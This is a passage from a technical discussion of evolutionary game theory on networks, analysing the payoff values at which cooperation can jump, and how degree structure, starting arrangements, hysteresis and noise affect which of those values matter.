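| 5 | 5–5 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| 3.75 | 3–5 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 3–3 | 0 | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 2.5 | 5–5 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 15/7 | 3–5 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 5/3 | 5–5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

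The columns add up to far less than 100% because in most combinations the cooperator's fraction of cooperating neighbours is no larger than the defector's, so no benefit, however large, can make up for the cost of cooperating.

Linking players only to others of the same degree removes half the candidate values. It also splits the network into a degree-3 population and a degree-5 population, so the overall cooperation curve is the average of two unrelated curves. Linking players of degree 3 only to players of degree 5 removes one value, 3, but moves the highest weight from 5 to the four values that require unequal degrees.

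When players are linked regardless of degree, the weights are all multiples of 1/64 and rank the candidates exactly as a plain count of combinations would. Links join degrees k_C and k_D in proportion to k_C × k_D, and this weight is divided equally among k_C × k_D combinations, so each combination's weight depends only on how many players have each degree. A plain count is therefore a reasonable shortcut when players are linked regardless of degree and each degree has the same number of players. If those numbers differ, the count needs to weight each combination by the product of the shares of players with the two degrees.

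If players copy their best neighbour, the tally must also include pairs of unlinked players who share a neighbour. In the network where players of degree 3 link only to players of degree 5, this makes b/c = 3 a candidate again, because a player of degree 5 can have two neighbours of degree 3.

### Changing the group sizes and the links separately

In a network where every player has degree 2 or 3, the highest b/c at which two players can tie is the largest possible difference in how generous they are divided by the smallest possible nonzero difference in how much help they get. This holds even if players treat each neighbour differently. The largest difference in generosity is always 1, when one player helps everyone and the other helps no one. The smallest difference in help is 1/2 for two players of degree 2, 1/3 for two players of degree 3 and 1/6 for one of each. The highest values of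 b/c at which these pairs can tie are therefore 2, 3 and 6.

Group size affects how common each kind of link is. If links form without regard to degree and the groups are equal, 16% of links are 2–2, 48% are 2–3 and 36% are 3–3. If nine players in ten have degree 2, the shares become 73%, 24% and 2%. Both networks contain all three kinds of link, so they have the same list of candidates, but comparisons between two degree-3 players are much rarer in the second. Changing the group sizes should therefore affect the height of the jumps in cooperation but not the values at which they can occur.

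One can also change who is linked to whom while keeping every player's degree the same. The usual way is to swap the ends of two links, and *Improving Network Degree Correlation by Degree-preserving Rewiring* (2024) uses this method. For example, if A is linked to B and C to D, one removes both links and joins A to C and B to D, so each player still has the same number of neighbours. If A and C have degree 2 and B and D have degree 3, the swap turns two 2–3 links into one 2–2 link and one 3–3 link, which raises the degree correlation.

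Such swaps change the number of links of each kind but not a prediction based only on the degree distribution. When a network has only two degrees, the number of links between players of different degree is 1 − r times the number expected if players were linked regardless of degree, where r is the degree correlation. The results for equal groups of degree 2 and degree 3 are as follows.

| Degree correlation | 2–2 links | 2–3 links | 3–3 links |
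| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.67 (lowest possible) | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| close to 1 | 40% | almost none | 60% |

The candidate at 6 should depend most on the rewiring, because it always requires comparing a player of degree 2 with one of degree 3, whereas ties at 2 and 3 can also arise between players of the same degree. As the correlation approaches 1, players of different degree are compared only at the few remaining links between the two groups, so reversing the outcomes of those comparisons should barely change the overall level of cooperation.

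### Why one correlation figure is not enough

The degree distribution and the correlation together determine the share of every kind of link in a network with two degrees, but not in one with three or more. A network with degrees 2, 3 and 5, for example, has six kinds of link. The degree distribution imposes three conditions on their shares, one for each degree, and the correlation imposes a fourth, which leaves two shares free to vary. Two such networks can therefore have the same degrees and the same correlation but different rankings of the candidates.

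The problem is worse on networks with large hubs. *Assortativity in geometric and scale-free networks* (Kaufmann, Schaller and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the degree distribution has a sufficiently heavy tail, the usual correlation coefficient is negative however the players are linked. Coefficients based on ranks avoid this flaw, but they can still miss strong tendencies that cancel each other out. Two such coefficients were close to zero on a network of YouTube users, as they were on an artificial network in which links were formed without regard to degree. Yet the YouTube network had strong tendencies for some degrees to be linked more often than expected and others less often.

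Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how the degrees at one end of a link vary with the degree at the other end. A tally of candidates needs the same information. For pairwise comparison, one can go through the links, let each end in turn be the cooperator, and add 1/(k_C × k_D) to the tally for the value that each permitted combination of neighbour counts produces. This requires the full network, or at least a table of how many links join each pair of degrees. A list of players' degrees is not enough, because Kaufmann and colleagues also found that in many real networks, which players are linked depends on their degrees.

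Degree correlation can also affect cooperation. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) summarises earlier work by Rong and colleagues on scale-free networks. Linking players of similar degree promoted defection because it connected the hubs to each other, while linking players of dissimilar degree could save cooperators from extinction because an isolated hub gave them a refuge. A list of degrees misses this effect because it doesn't show the routes by which defectors can reach a hub.

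### Neighbour counts are not equally likely

Multiplicity gives every combination of neighbour counts the same weight, as if a cooperator of degree 5 were just as likely to have no cooperating neighbours as to have two. This is wrong even before players start copying each other, because if half the players cooperate at random, most have a mixture of cooperating and defecting neighbours.

For the network with equal groups of degree 3 and degree 5, one can calculate the difference exactly. When a cooperator is linked to a defector, each of their other neighbours cooperates with probability 1/2. The last column of the table gives the probability that such a link has a combination of neighbour counts that produces each candidate, if links form regardless of degree.

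| Candidate b/c | Weight if all counts are equally likely | Frequency at a random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 7.5 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 3.75 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 15/7 | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 5/3 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The four values that require links between nodes of degree 3 and degree 5 have the same multiplicity, but with a random start, ties at 15 are six times as common as ties at 15/7. A tie at 15 requires the cooperator to have a slightly larger fraction of cooperating neighbours than the defector, such as two out of five against one out of three. The lead must be much larger at 15/7, such as four out of five against one out of three. All the lower candidates get less weight because they require larger leads.

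The last column is still only a starting point, because copying soon gathers cooperators into clusters, where large leads are more common. Khalil and colleagues also point out that a different initial share of cooperators may select different transitions from the same list.

Their own results for random regular networks of degree 3 show that ranking candidates by multiplicity, the number of times each value arises, can mislead. With S = 0.4, the values T = 0.6 and T = 1.2 each arise twice, but cooperation changed sharply at 1.2 and not visibly at 0.6. It also changed sharply at 1.8, which arises only once. Raising S slightly, to 0.41, makes every candidate arise once, so multiplicity no longer ranks them.

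The simulations with eight neighbours per player also suggest that multiplicity alone is a poor basis for ranking the candidates. Segovia-Martin's lattice and random regular network have identical multiplicities, yet cooperation finally collapsed at 5/3 on the lattice and first dropped sharply at 8/7 on the random network. The ratios 5/3 and 8/7 each arise from only one combination, while 4/3 and 3/2 each arise from two.

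### What a fair test would compare

A jump close to a candidate is weak evidence if most of the range is close to one. Two players of degree 50 can produce 386 candidate values, and 96% of the range from T = 1 to T = 2 lies within 0.01 of at least one of them. The 20% cutoff leaves 22 values, and 41% of the range lies within 0.01 of one of these. A single jump that close to a selected value could therefore easily be chance. If the jumps were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, four out of four would land that close about 3% of the time.

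Other fields have formal versions of this calculation. *A Coincidence Null Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (2020) gives the probability that at least one event, among events scattered at random along a line, falls within a distance τ of an unrelated point. With λ events per unit of length, this probability is 1 − exp(−2λτ), where the 2 appears because the event may be on either side of the point. For 22 values and a distance of 0.01, the formula gives 36%. The true figure of 41% is higher because these ratios are spaced more evenly than random points.

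In simulations without noise, a jump has to fall at a candidate, so agreement with the complete list confirms only that the list and the program are correct. The ranking can still be wrong, and it should be tested against jumps that are equally likely at each of the 386 candidates rather than at random positions. Such a jump would fall on one of the 22 selected values about 6% of the time. This stricter test requires simulating values of T close enough together to distinguish neighbouring candidates, some of which are less than 0.0005 apart.

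A fair test would also count the selected values with no jump nearby. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) describes how to count matches between two sets of events and compare the result with random models. *CoinCalc* (2016), which presents software for this kind of analysis, calculates the matches as a share of each set separately. For cooperation curves, the first share would be the proportion of jumps with a selected value nearby, and the second would be the proportion of selected values with a jump nearby. A looser cutoff, which selects more values, raises the first share but usually lowers the second.

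One can avoid the cutoff by measuring the size of the jump at every candidate, including those where it is zero, and checking whether larger jumps go with higher multiplicities. Shuffling the multiplicities among the candidates many times shows how strong a relationship to expect by chance. Comparing the results for plain multiplicities, link-weighted ones and ones that allow for unequal neighbour counts would show how much each refinement improves the ranking.

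Even a good result on that test could arise because simple ratios are common candidates on any network. To rule this out, one can compare each simulated curve with the list for a different network. If players treat all neighbours alike and copy their best neighbour, averaged payoffs give a network with degrees 2 and 3 four candidates above b/c = 1, namely 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. A network with degrees 3 and 5 has ten, and the two lists share only 1.5 and 3. Jumps at 2 and 6 on the network with degrees 2 and 3 would therefore be evidence that its own degrees matter, while jumps at 1.5 and 3 would fit either list.

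## Checking whether the required cooperators and defectors meet

A candidate value can change cooperation only if the cooperator and defector whose payoffs are equal at that value compare them during play. Khalil and colleagues call this the dynamic condition. They require some chance of finding a cooperator of degree k_C next to a defector of degree k_D.

That wording leaves out the neighbour counts. When everyone has degree 3, any neighbouring cooperator and defector satisfy it, so it excludes no candidates until one behaviour dies out. One must also check that the cooperator has m cooperating neighbours while the defector has n.

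### Three requirements

The full condition has three parts:

1. The network contains a link between a player of degree k_C and a player of degree k_D.
2. At some moment, the player of degree k_C cooperates and the player of degree k_D defects.
3. At that same moment, the cooperator has m cooperating neighbours and the defector has n.

The links never change, so one can check them before running a simulation. The other two requirements depend on the starting arrangement and on who copies whom. For example, in a network with degrees 3 and 5, averaged payoffs and pairwise comparison, the candidate b/c = 15/7 can arise from two ties. In the first, a cooperator of degree 5 with four cooperating neighbours earns the same as a defector of degree 3 with one cooperating neighbour. In the second, a cooperator of degree 3 with two cooperating neighbours earns the same as a defector of degree 5 with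 one. If all players of degree 5 come to cooperate, only the first tie remains possible.

Short loops in the network can make some neighbour counts impossible. *The topological issues of cooperation* (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, 2011) uses a version of the donation game with accumulated payoffs. When everyone has degree 8, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours ties with a linked defector who has n when b/c = 8/(m − n). Without short loops, m − n can be any whole number from 1 to 6, so the candidate values are 8, 4, 8/3, 2, 8/5 and 4/3. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman count at most four of these on the lattice where each player has eight neighbours. Linked players there share at least two neighbours, and a shared cooperator adds one to both m and n, so m − n cannot exceed 4. This rules out 8/5 and 4/3. In their simulations, cooperators survived only when b/c was above 4, so 8/3 and 2 had no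 effect either.

Large hubs allow many neighbour counts that hardly ever occur. Two linked players of degree 50 tie at T = 49/33 only if all 49 of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate and exactly 33 of the defector's neighbours do. If half the players cooperate at random, the chance of the first condition alone is 1 in 2^49, about 1 in 560 trillion. Copying can later surround a hub with cooperators, but both conditions must still hold when the two players compare payoffs. This helps explain why Khalil and colleagues found so many inactive candidates on networks with many distinct degrees.

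### How the noise-free runs ended

In the noise-free simulations of degree-3 networks by Khalil and colleagues, the populations on either side of a jump often differed in more than their share of cooperators. There were three kinds of long-run state:

- **Consensus.** Everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Nobody has a different behaviour to copy, so nothing can change again.
- **Frozen domains.** Connected groups of players never change their behaviour, while the players on the borders between them keep switching. This happened at S = −0.4 and T = 0.55, for example.
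- **Constant switching.** Every player goes back and forth between cooperating and defecting, as at S = 0.4 and T = 1.55.

A closed loop of cooperators can persist while the nodes next to it keep switching strategy. Suppose S = 0 and T = 1.5. Each member of the loop has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. A defector next to the loop with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.5, so it copies a loop member and cooperates. It then earns only 1, less than the 1.5 earned by the defectors on its other side, and soon switches back. The loop survives as long as no defector next to it has two cooperating neighbours, because such a defector would earn 3, more than the loop's members.

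Similar small cases explain the six regions that Khalil and colleagues found when they varied T and S together on networks of 100 players. Two linked cooperators surrounded by defectors earn 1 + 2S each, while the defectors next to them earn T, so the pair grows if T is below 1 + 2S. Two linked defectors surrounded by cooperators earn 2T each, while the cooperators next to them earn 2 + S, so that pair grows if T is above 1 + S/2.

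| Can a pair of cooperators grow? | Can a pair of defectors grow? | Value of T | Long-run state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | any | nearly everyone cooperates |
| yes | yes | any | everyone keeps switching |
| no | no | below (2 + S)/3 | frozen domains |
| no | no | above (2 + S)/3 | frozen domains with a different share of cooperators |
| no | yes | below 2 + S | very few cooperators, some players switching |
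| no | yes | above 2 + S | everyone defects |

Both pairs can grow only if S is positive, which is why constant switching occurred only in the Snowdrift game. S must be negative for neither pair to be able to grow. A loop of cooperators loses its protection at the value 2 + S, and a lone defector starts to earn more than the cooperators around it at the value (2 + S)/3.

### A tie can occur and change almost nothing

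Khalil and colleagues describe the static and dynamic conditions together as "necessary and sufficient" for cooperation to jump when there is no noise. The conditions are necessary because matched runs just below and just above a candidate payoff value stay identical until a cooperator and a defector whose payoffs are equal at that value compare payoffs.

But the conditions are not sufficient, as their simulations with S = 0.4 show. A tie at T = 0.9 requires a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and a defector with two. If a random half of the players cooperate, a quarter of all links between cooperators and defectors have these counts, more than any other combination. Many early comparisons therefore had different results above and below 0.9, but nearly everyone ended up cooperating in both cases.

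The candidate at T = 0.8 has a lasting effect that is too small to see. Above 0.8, a lone defector earns 3T, more than the 2.4 of its cooperating neighbours, so one of them copies it. The two defectors then earn 2T each, which is less than 2.4 if T is below 1.2, so one of them soon switches back to cooperation. The remaining defector again earns more than its neighbours, so it never dies out and can wander through the network. Below 0.8, a lone defector earns less than its neighbours and disappears.

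When wandering defectors meet, some disappear, so only a handful are left among 1,000 players. These few barely affect the average level of cooperation. The state that Khalil and colleagues call full cooperation just below T = 1.2 must therefore include at least one defector, unless a run started without any. Szabó and Fáth describe the same wandering on the lattice with eight neighbours per player for T between 7/8 and 1. When two defectors meet on that lattice, one usually disappears, but a defector can also split into two.

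### Why hubs tend to cooperate

In networks where nodes have unequal degrees, copying affects which nodes cooperate, and so which ties between cooperators and defectors can occur. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found that cooperators come to occupy the best-connected positions in scale-free networks. When payoffs accumulate across a node's ties, a hub can earn a high total and attract imitators whether it cooperates or defects, so degree alone doesn't explain why cooperators come to occupy these positions.

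When neighbours copy a hub, a cooperating hub earns more, while a defecting hub loses the cooperators it was exploiting. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* (2020) describes the same process in group games, where a defecting hub easily converts its neighbours, after which nobody around it provides any benefit.

Suppose two linked hubs each have ten other neighbours, which have no other links. Everyone cooperates except one of the hubs, and T = 1.5 in the simplified game. The cooperating hub earns 10 and the defecting hub earns 16.5. The defecting hub's ten other neighbours earn nothing, so they start to copy it. Once five of them have switched to defecting, the defecting hub has six cooperating neighbours left and earns 9, less than the cooperating hub's 10.

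If the defecting hub copies the other hub at this point, it earns 6 as a cooperator. The five neighbours that defected earn only 1.5 each, so they copy it and cooperate again. But if all ten of its outer neighbours defect before it switches, it earns only 1 as a cooperator, less than the defectors around it, and may return to defection. The cooperating hub might also copy the defecting one early on, while the defecting hub still earns more. This is less likely than an outer player copying its hub, because the cooperating hub has 11 neighbours to choose from and each outer player has only one.

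*Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) studied this arrangement of two hubs. Cooperation around the defecting hub fell almost to zero before the cooperating hub converted it. Adding a group of players between the hubs prevented this conversion. These players kept switching strategies and shielded the defecting hub, so the players around it continued to defect.

Hubs don't always end up cooperating. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) found that having many hubs is not enough to ensure cooperation, because how the network is linked affects which hubs become cooperators. How payoffs are added up also matters. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007), Szolnoki, Perc and Danku found that when payoffs took account of degree, cooperators still tended to occupy hubs but often lost them to defectors.

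Because of this sorting, ties between cooperators and defecting hubs with many cooperating neighbours are likely to occur mainly near the start of a run, while ties between cooperating hubs and low-degree defectors can continue throughout.

### Groups that never stop cooperating

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues tracked individual players after the level of cooperation had settled. Each network had 4,000 players and an average degree of 4, and the players used the simplified game with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. The researchers let each population evolve for at least 5,000 time steps and then followed it for another 10,000. Some players always cooperated, some always defected, and the rest switched. Over a wide range of T, the players who switched were the largest group.

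On scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected core that included the hubs. On Erdős–Rényi networks, they formed several separate cores over much of the range of T. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues suggest that a single core lasts longer because fewer of its members are next to players who switch strategies.

Whether a core survives depends on the static condition at its border. A member with m cooperating neighbours is safe if none of its defecting neighbours has more than m/T cooperating neighbours. Each member of a simple loop has two cooperating neighbours (m = 2), and every defector next to the loop has at least one, so the loop cannot be safe once T exceeds 2.

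On Erdős–Rényi networks, the chance that a core existed dropped suddenly to zero at T = 2. On scale-free networks, every population still had a core beyond T = 2, probably because core members linked to several hubs and other cooperators have more than two cooperating neighbours. T = 2 is a candidate value on both kinds of network, but the cores that depend on it matter far more on Erdős–Rényi networks.

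### Giving cooperators the best-connected positions

Most simulations place the first cooperators at random. *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators* (Brask and Brask, 2024) compared this with two other arrangements. In one, players with more neighbours were more likely to start as cooperators. In the other, the half of the players with the highest degrees started as cooperators and the rest as defectors. The networks had 1,000 players and an average degree of 10. The players used accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, and each setting had 50 runs.

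On ordinary scale-free networks, both arrangements increased cooperation in the simplified game by almost the same amount at every T tested above 1. On ordinary Erdős–Rényi networks, neither had a noticeable effect. Brask and Brask point out that a cooperator earns more than a defector only if it has more than T times as many cooperating neighbours. Degrees on an Erdős–Rényi network are too similar for a cooperator's extra links to give it this advantage often enough.

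They then rewired the networks to make the degree correlation as high as possible while keeping each network connected. On the rewired Erdős–Rényi networks, starting with exactly the best-connected half of players as cooperators increased the final share of cooperators at every T above 1, and that share generally stayed above about 20%. Making well-connected players more likely to start as cooperators did not have this effect.

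Rewiring had grouped players of similar degree into clusters with few links between them. Defectors quickly took over one cluster, then stalled at the links to the next. These few links no longer protected the cooperators when some defectors started inside their clusters. The starting positions thus affected which cooperators and defectors met, even though the degrees, the links and the initial share of cooperators were the same.

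Some of this cooperation might have disappeared in longer runs. The runs lasted 10,000 time steps, and defectors that stalled between clusters sometimes broke through after a long delay. The final shares of cooperators also fell into separate groups, depending on where the defectors had stalled, so few individual runs may have ended near the average.

### Starting with fewer cooperators

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman started some populations with 50% cooperators and others with 10%. Some cooperators always survived in populations that started at 50%, but they died out in many that started at 10%. Lattices had more cooperation than random networks of the same degree when populations started at 50%, but cooperators survived in fewer runs on lattices when populations started at 10%.

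On the lattice with eight neighbours per player, the outcome can depend on whether the random start contains a two-by-two block of cooperators. Each member of the block has three cooperating neighbours, while a defector outside touches at most two members, so the block can grow if b/c is above 8. A group of three cooperators cannot survive, because a defector that touches all three has more cooperating neighbours than any of them.

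If each of N players cooperates at the start with probability p, Kuperman and Risau-Gusman estimate the chance of at least one such block as 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N. For 1,000 players, this is about 10% when p = 0.1 and almost 100% when p = 0.5. Two studies with the same network and payoffs can therefore report different levels of cooperation only because they started with different shares of cooperators. The formula overestimates how often cooperation spreads, because cooperators outside the block can also raise the payoffs of the defectors next to it.

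### Whether collapse and recovery happen at the same value

Simulations usually start each run from a new random arrangement, but players in a real population would keep their current behaviour when a payoff changed. In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) imitated this by raising and lowering T in small steps and starting each step from the end state of the previous one. Their networks had 120,000 players, who played the simplified game with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation.

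Cooperation followed the same curve in both directions if T was reversed while both behaviours were still common. If T was reversed only after almost everyone cooperated or almost everyone defected, the result depended on the network.

| Network | Result after almost everyone behaved alike |
| --- | --- |
| Random regular | same curve in both directions |
| Erdős–Rényi | different curves on every network |
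| Scale-free | clearly different curves on about 5% of 5,000 networks |

The scale-free figure depended on how close the players came to all cooperating or all defecting. A repeat of the test on 100 scale-free networks used a rule that stopped either behaviour from dying out, and reversed T when only 20 cooperators or 20 defectors remained. The curves then differed on every network.

The groups of permanent cooperators explain the difference on Erdős–Rényi networks. As T rose, one huge group held together until about T = 1.16, then broke into roughly 160 groups by T = 1.23. Above T = 2, almost no cooperators were left. When T fell, the tiny remaining group did not grow much until about T = 1.6, so cooperation stayed below its earlier level. The curves for rising and falling T nearly met between 1.5 and 1.23. Below 1.23, the curves separated again because the groups merged more slowly than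 they had broken apart.

On scale-free networks with different curves, cooperation became almost complete again only when T fell below 1, where there is no temptation to defect. The payoff value at which cooperation collapses therefore cannot always be used to estimate where it will recover. The candidate payoff values are the same in both directions, but the population no longer has the same groups of cooperators to compare with defectors.

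This fits a broader result by Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, who found that networks with equal degrees promote the coexistence of cooperators and defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while networks with unequal degrees promote coordination, in which each behaviour does better when it is already common. A population's history should therefore matter more when degrees are unequal.

On any network, once the last cooperator disappears, nobody can copy cooperation, and no payoff change can bring it back. The same is true of defection. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore used very large networks and reversed T just before either behaviour died out. A study that starts each run from the end state at the previous payoff must do the same or occasionally add new cooperators.

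### A practical check

One can test a candidate under pairwise comparison without noise as follows:

1. Choose one payoff value between the candidate and the next lower one, and another between the candidate and the next higher one.
2. Run the simulation at both values with the same starting arrangements and random numbers.
3. Each time a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs in the lower run, record both degrees, both neighbour counts and the time.
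4. Count the comparisons that would be ties at the candidate value.

A run with no tying comparison is identical to its partner on the other side of the candidate payoff value. So if only 3% of runs contain a tying comparison, average cooperation can differ by at most 3 percentage points between the two sides. If most runs contain one, this limit is too loose to tell whether cooperation changes, and one has to compare the final shares of cooperators.

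The times and neighbour counts help explain the result. With S = 0.4 and degree 3, comparisons that tie at T = 0.9 would be common early and become rare as cooperation spread. Cooperators with no cooperating neighbours and those with two both produce the candidate T = 1.2, but separate counts would distinguish them.

A less demanding method records all links between cooperators and defectors at a few moments, grouped by degree and neighbour count. This shows which comparisons are possible at those moments, but it can miss combinations that last only briefly. A single snapshot at the end is especially unreliable, because a comparison that decided the outcome may no longer be possible by then.

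If players copy their best neighbour, the cooperator and defector with equal payoffs may not be linked, so for each player one should record the highest-earning cooperator and the highest-earning defector among that player and its neighbours. With any copying rule, the results apply only to the starting arrangements tested. To find the payoff value at which cooperation recovers after a collapse, one needs to repeat the check from the state the collapse left.

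## Allowing for noise in players' choices

The proof that cooperation can change only at a candidate value assumes that players never copy a neighbour who earns less. In most simulations, they occasionally do. The share of cooperators can then change at any payoff value, and the candidate values at best mark where it changes fastest.

### From a jump to a slope

The table shows the probability that a player using the Fermi rule copies a neighbour whose payoff is slightly lower or slightly higher than their own, at four levels of noise, θ (many papers write K).

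| Neighbour's lead | θ = 0 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.7% | 27% | 47.5% |
| −0.01 | 0 | 27% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 73% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 99.3% | 73% | 52.5% |

The probability rises from 10% to 90% as the lead goes from −2.2θ to 2.2θ. A lead of 0.05 is therefore almost as decisive at θ = 0.01 as it would be without noise, but it hardly matters at θ = 0.5.

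Without noise, cooperation on random regular networks with degree 3 and S = 0.4 drops at T = 1.2, where a defector earning 2T overtakes a cooperator earning 2.4. Noise spreads this drop over a range of T. Khalil and colleagues divide the difference in payoffs by 3T, so if θ = 0.01, the chance that the cooperator copies the defector rises from 10% to 90% between T = 1.16 and T = 1.24. If θ = 0.05, the same rise stretches from T = 1.03 to T = 1.44. If θ = 0.5, the chance levels off at 79% however large T becomes. In their simulations with a little noise, the cooperation curves sloped but were still steepest near candidate values.

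On networks with hubs, the slopes overlap. For two players of degree 50 who tie at T = 3/2, the same calculation gives a slope at least 0.10 wide when θ = 0.01. Degrees of up to 50 produce 376 candidates between 1 and 2, so a slope of that width covers about 40 of them on average.

### Why a finite population has no true jump

At any θ above zero, every copying probability varies smoothly with the payoffs. The expected share of cooperators after a given number of steps is a sum over all possible runs, each weighted by a product of these probabilities. In a finite population this sum has finitely many terms, so it varies smoothly too. Simulating enough closely spaced payoff values would therefore reveal a slope even where a curve looks vertical.

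Noise also eventually ends the mixed states that can last forever without it. Wherever a cooperator is next to a defector, either might copy the other, so on a connected network some sequence of copies leads from any mixture to a uniform population. Such a sequence may be extremely unlikely, but it will happen given unlimited time, so only full cooperation and full defection are permanent. The long-run share of cooperators, taken literally, is therefore the probability that the population ends in full cooperation.

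Simulations measure the level around which cooperation hovers before one behaviour dies out, which is more useful than the final outcome. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, therefore average only over periods when both behaviours are present. In a large population, both can persist for far longer than anyone could simulate.

### Noise affects which candidates matter

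Zhuk and colleagues varied the noise in populations where half the players had degree 3, half had degree 5, and players could treat each neighbour differently. Substantial changes in cooperation still coincided with candidate values, but which ones depended on the noise level. With low noise, cooperation changed near b = 7.5 (with c = 1), but that change disappeared when they raised their noise setting, α, to 0.1.

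A possible reason is that a tie at b = 7.5 arises only if one player helps everyone, the other helps no one, and the first player's fraction of helping neighbours exceeds the second's by 2/15. As b increases, the difference between their average payoffs, in units of b, approaches 2/15 but never exceeds it, so noise of about that size blurs the comparison even when b is far above 7.5. Ties at b = 3 can involve differences of up to 1/3 between the fractions, so they should withstand more noise.

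The values of α are not comparable with Khalil and colleagues' values of θ, because Zhuk and colleagues use averaged payoffs and divide the difference between them by b as well as by α. They also found that cooperation could be highest at an intermediate α, and that this α was lower when the benefits were larger.

In a second experiment, Zhuk and colleagues ran the simplified game on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks of 500 players with an average degree of 4. Each player compared its payoff with that of one neighbour and could copy the neighbour only if the neighbour had earned more. The probability of copying was D/(2Γ), up to a maximum of 1, where D is the payoff difference divided by T times the larger degree. Γ sets how large the difference must be before copying is certain. At Γ = 0.5 cooperation changed smoothly with T, while at a smaller Γ the curve had distinct plateaus.

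A smooth curve can arise without players making mistakes, since nobody in this experiment ever copied a lower earner. Copying only has to become gradually more likely as the other player's payoff lead grows. Where every possible lead exceeds 2Γ, only the order of payoffs matters and the curve is exactly flat, whereas under the Fermi rule it can only be nearly flat.

### Frozen groups and helpful noise

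Khalil and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and raised θ on random regular networks of 1,000 players with degree 3. At T = 0.65 and S = −0.4, the frozen groups that form without noise survived up to about θ = 0.02. Above that, each run ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and the probability of each outcome depended on T and θ.

The closest contest at these payoffs is between a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, who earns 1.6, and a defector with two, who earns 1.3. After division by 3T, the cooperator's lead is 0.15. The chance that it copies the defector anyway rises very steeply with noise:

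| θ | Chance of copying the lower earner |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.02 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 170 |

Khalil and colleagues interpret the change near 0.02 as a sign of a discontinuous phase transition in large populations. The steepness of these odds allows another explanation, that the frozen groups below 0.02 are breaking up too slowly for the runs to show it. If so, longer runs would put the limit at a lower θ.

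More noise can raise or lower cooperation. Once θ was high enough to break up the frozen groups, the chance of ending in full cooperation could rise to a peak at an intermediate θ and then fall. But at S = 0.4 and T = 1.18, just below the tie at T = 1.2, everyone cooperated without noise, and cooperation was lowest at an intermediate θ.

Noise alone can cause a sudden change in cooperation. In a population of 100 players, all linked to each other, with T = 1.2 and S = 0.4, average cooperation rose from about 0.65 to almost 1 near θ = 0.35. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, so a tie between payoffs can't explain the rise.

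### Phase transitions that fall between ties

A payoff tie occurs at the same value whatever the population size. At a phase transition, the lasting state of the whole population changes, for example because cooperators can no longer persist. This change becomes fully sharp only as the population grows towards infinity, and where it occurs depends on the noise as well as the payoffs.

*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) reports simulations in which each player had four neighbours, also played against itself, and accumulated payoffs from the simplified game. Cooperation fell in steps near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, and the steps sharpened as noise decreased. With self-play, the static condition becomes T = (m + 1)/n, which under pairwise comparison gives only these two values strictly between 1 and 2. Cooperators died out above both values, at T = 1.8472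 for θ = 0.1 and T = 1.6644 for θ = 0.5.

The second threshold differs from 5/3 by 0.0023, and the margin of error is 0.0002. A coarser simulation could have been too imprecise to separate the two. A tie at 5/3 would also require a cooperator with no defecting neighbours, and no defector could compare itself with such a cooperator.

To find the thresholds, Szabó and Tőke measured the small share of cooperators left just before extinction, on lattices of up to 1,000 by 1,000 players. They then fitted the formula

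share of cooperators ∝ (T_c − T)^β

and took the T_c that gave the best fit. For θ = 0.1, the exponent β was 0.56, close to the 0.58 expected for directed percolation. This is a family of models in which something spreads between neighbours and cannot return once it has died out, like an infection with no outside source.

Hauert and Szabó used the same kind of fit for the donation game on a square lattice without self-play. Ties there occur when c/b is a multiple of 1/4, so the highest finite candidate value of b/c is 4. At θ = 0.1, with payoffs measured in units of b, cooperators survived only if c/b was below 0.0211, which means the benefit had to be more than 47 times the cost. Predicting recovery at b/c = 4 would therefore underestimate the required ratio by a factor of almost twelve.

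Villegas and Meloni (2026) used a different method in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*. They put a single cooperator on a triangular lattice of defectors, where everyone has six neighbours, and recorded how often its descendants survived. With T fixed at 1.1, they looked for the value of S at which the survival probability, plotted against time on logarithmic scales, follows a straight line. The curve bends upwards if cooperators can persist and downwards if they cannot. They used about 10 million runs for each value of S.

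None of the measured thresholds is a tie:

| Simulation | θ | What dies out | Threshold | Nearest ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szabó and Tőke | 0.1 | cooperators | T = 1.8472 | 3/2 and 2 |
| Szabó and Tőke | 0.5 | cooperators | T = 1.6644 | 3/2 and 2 |
| Szabó and Tőke | 0.5 | defectors | T = 1.2687 | 1 and 4/3 |
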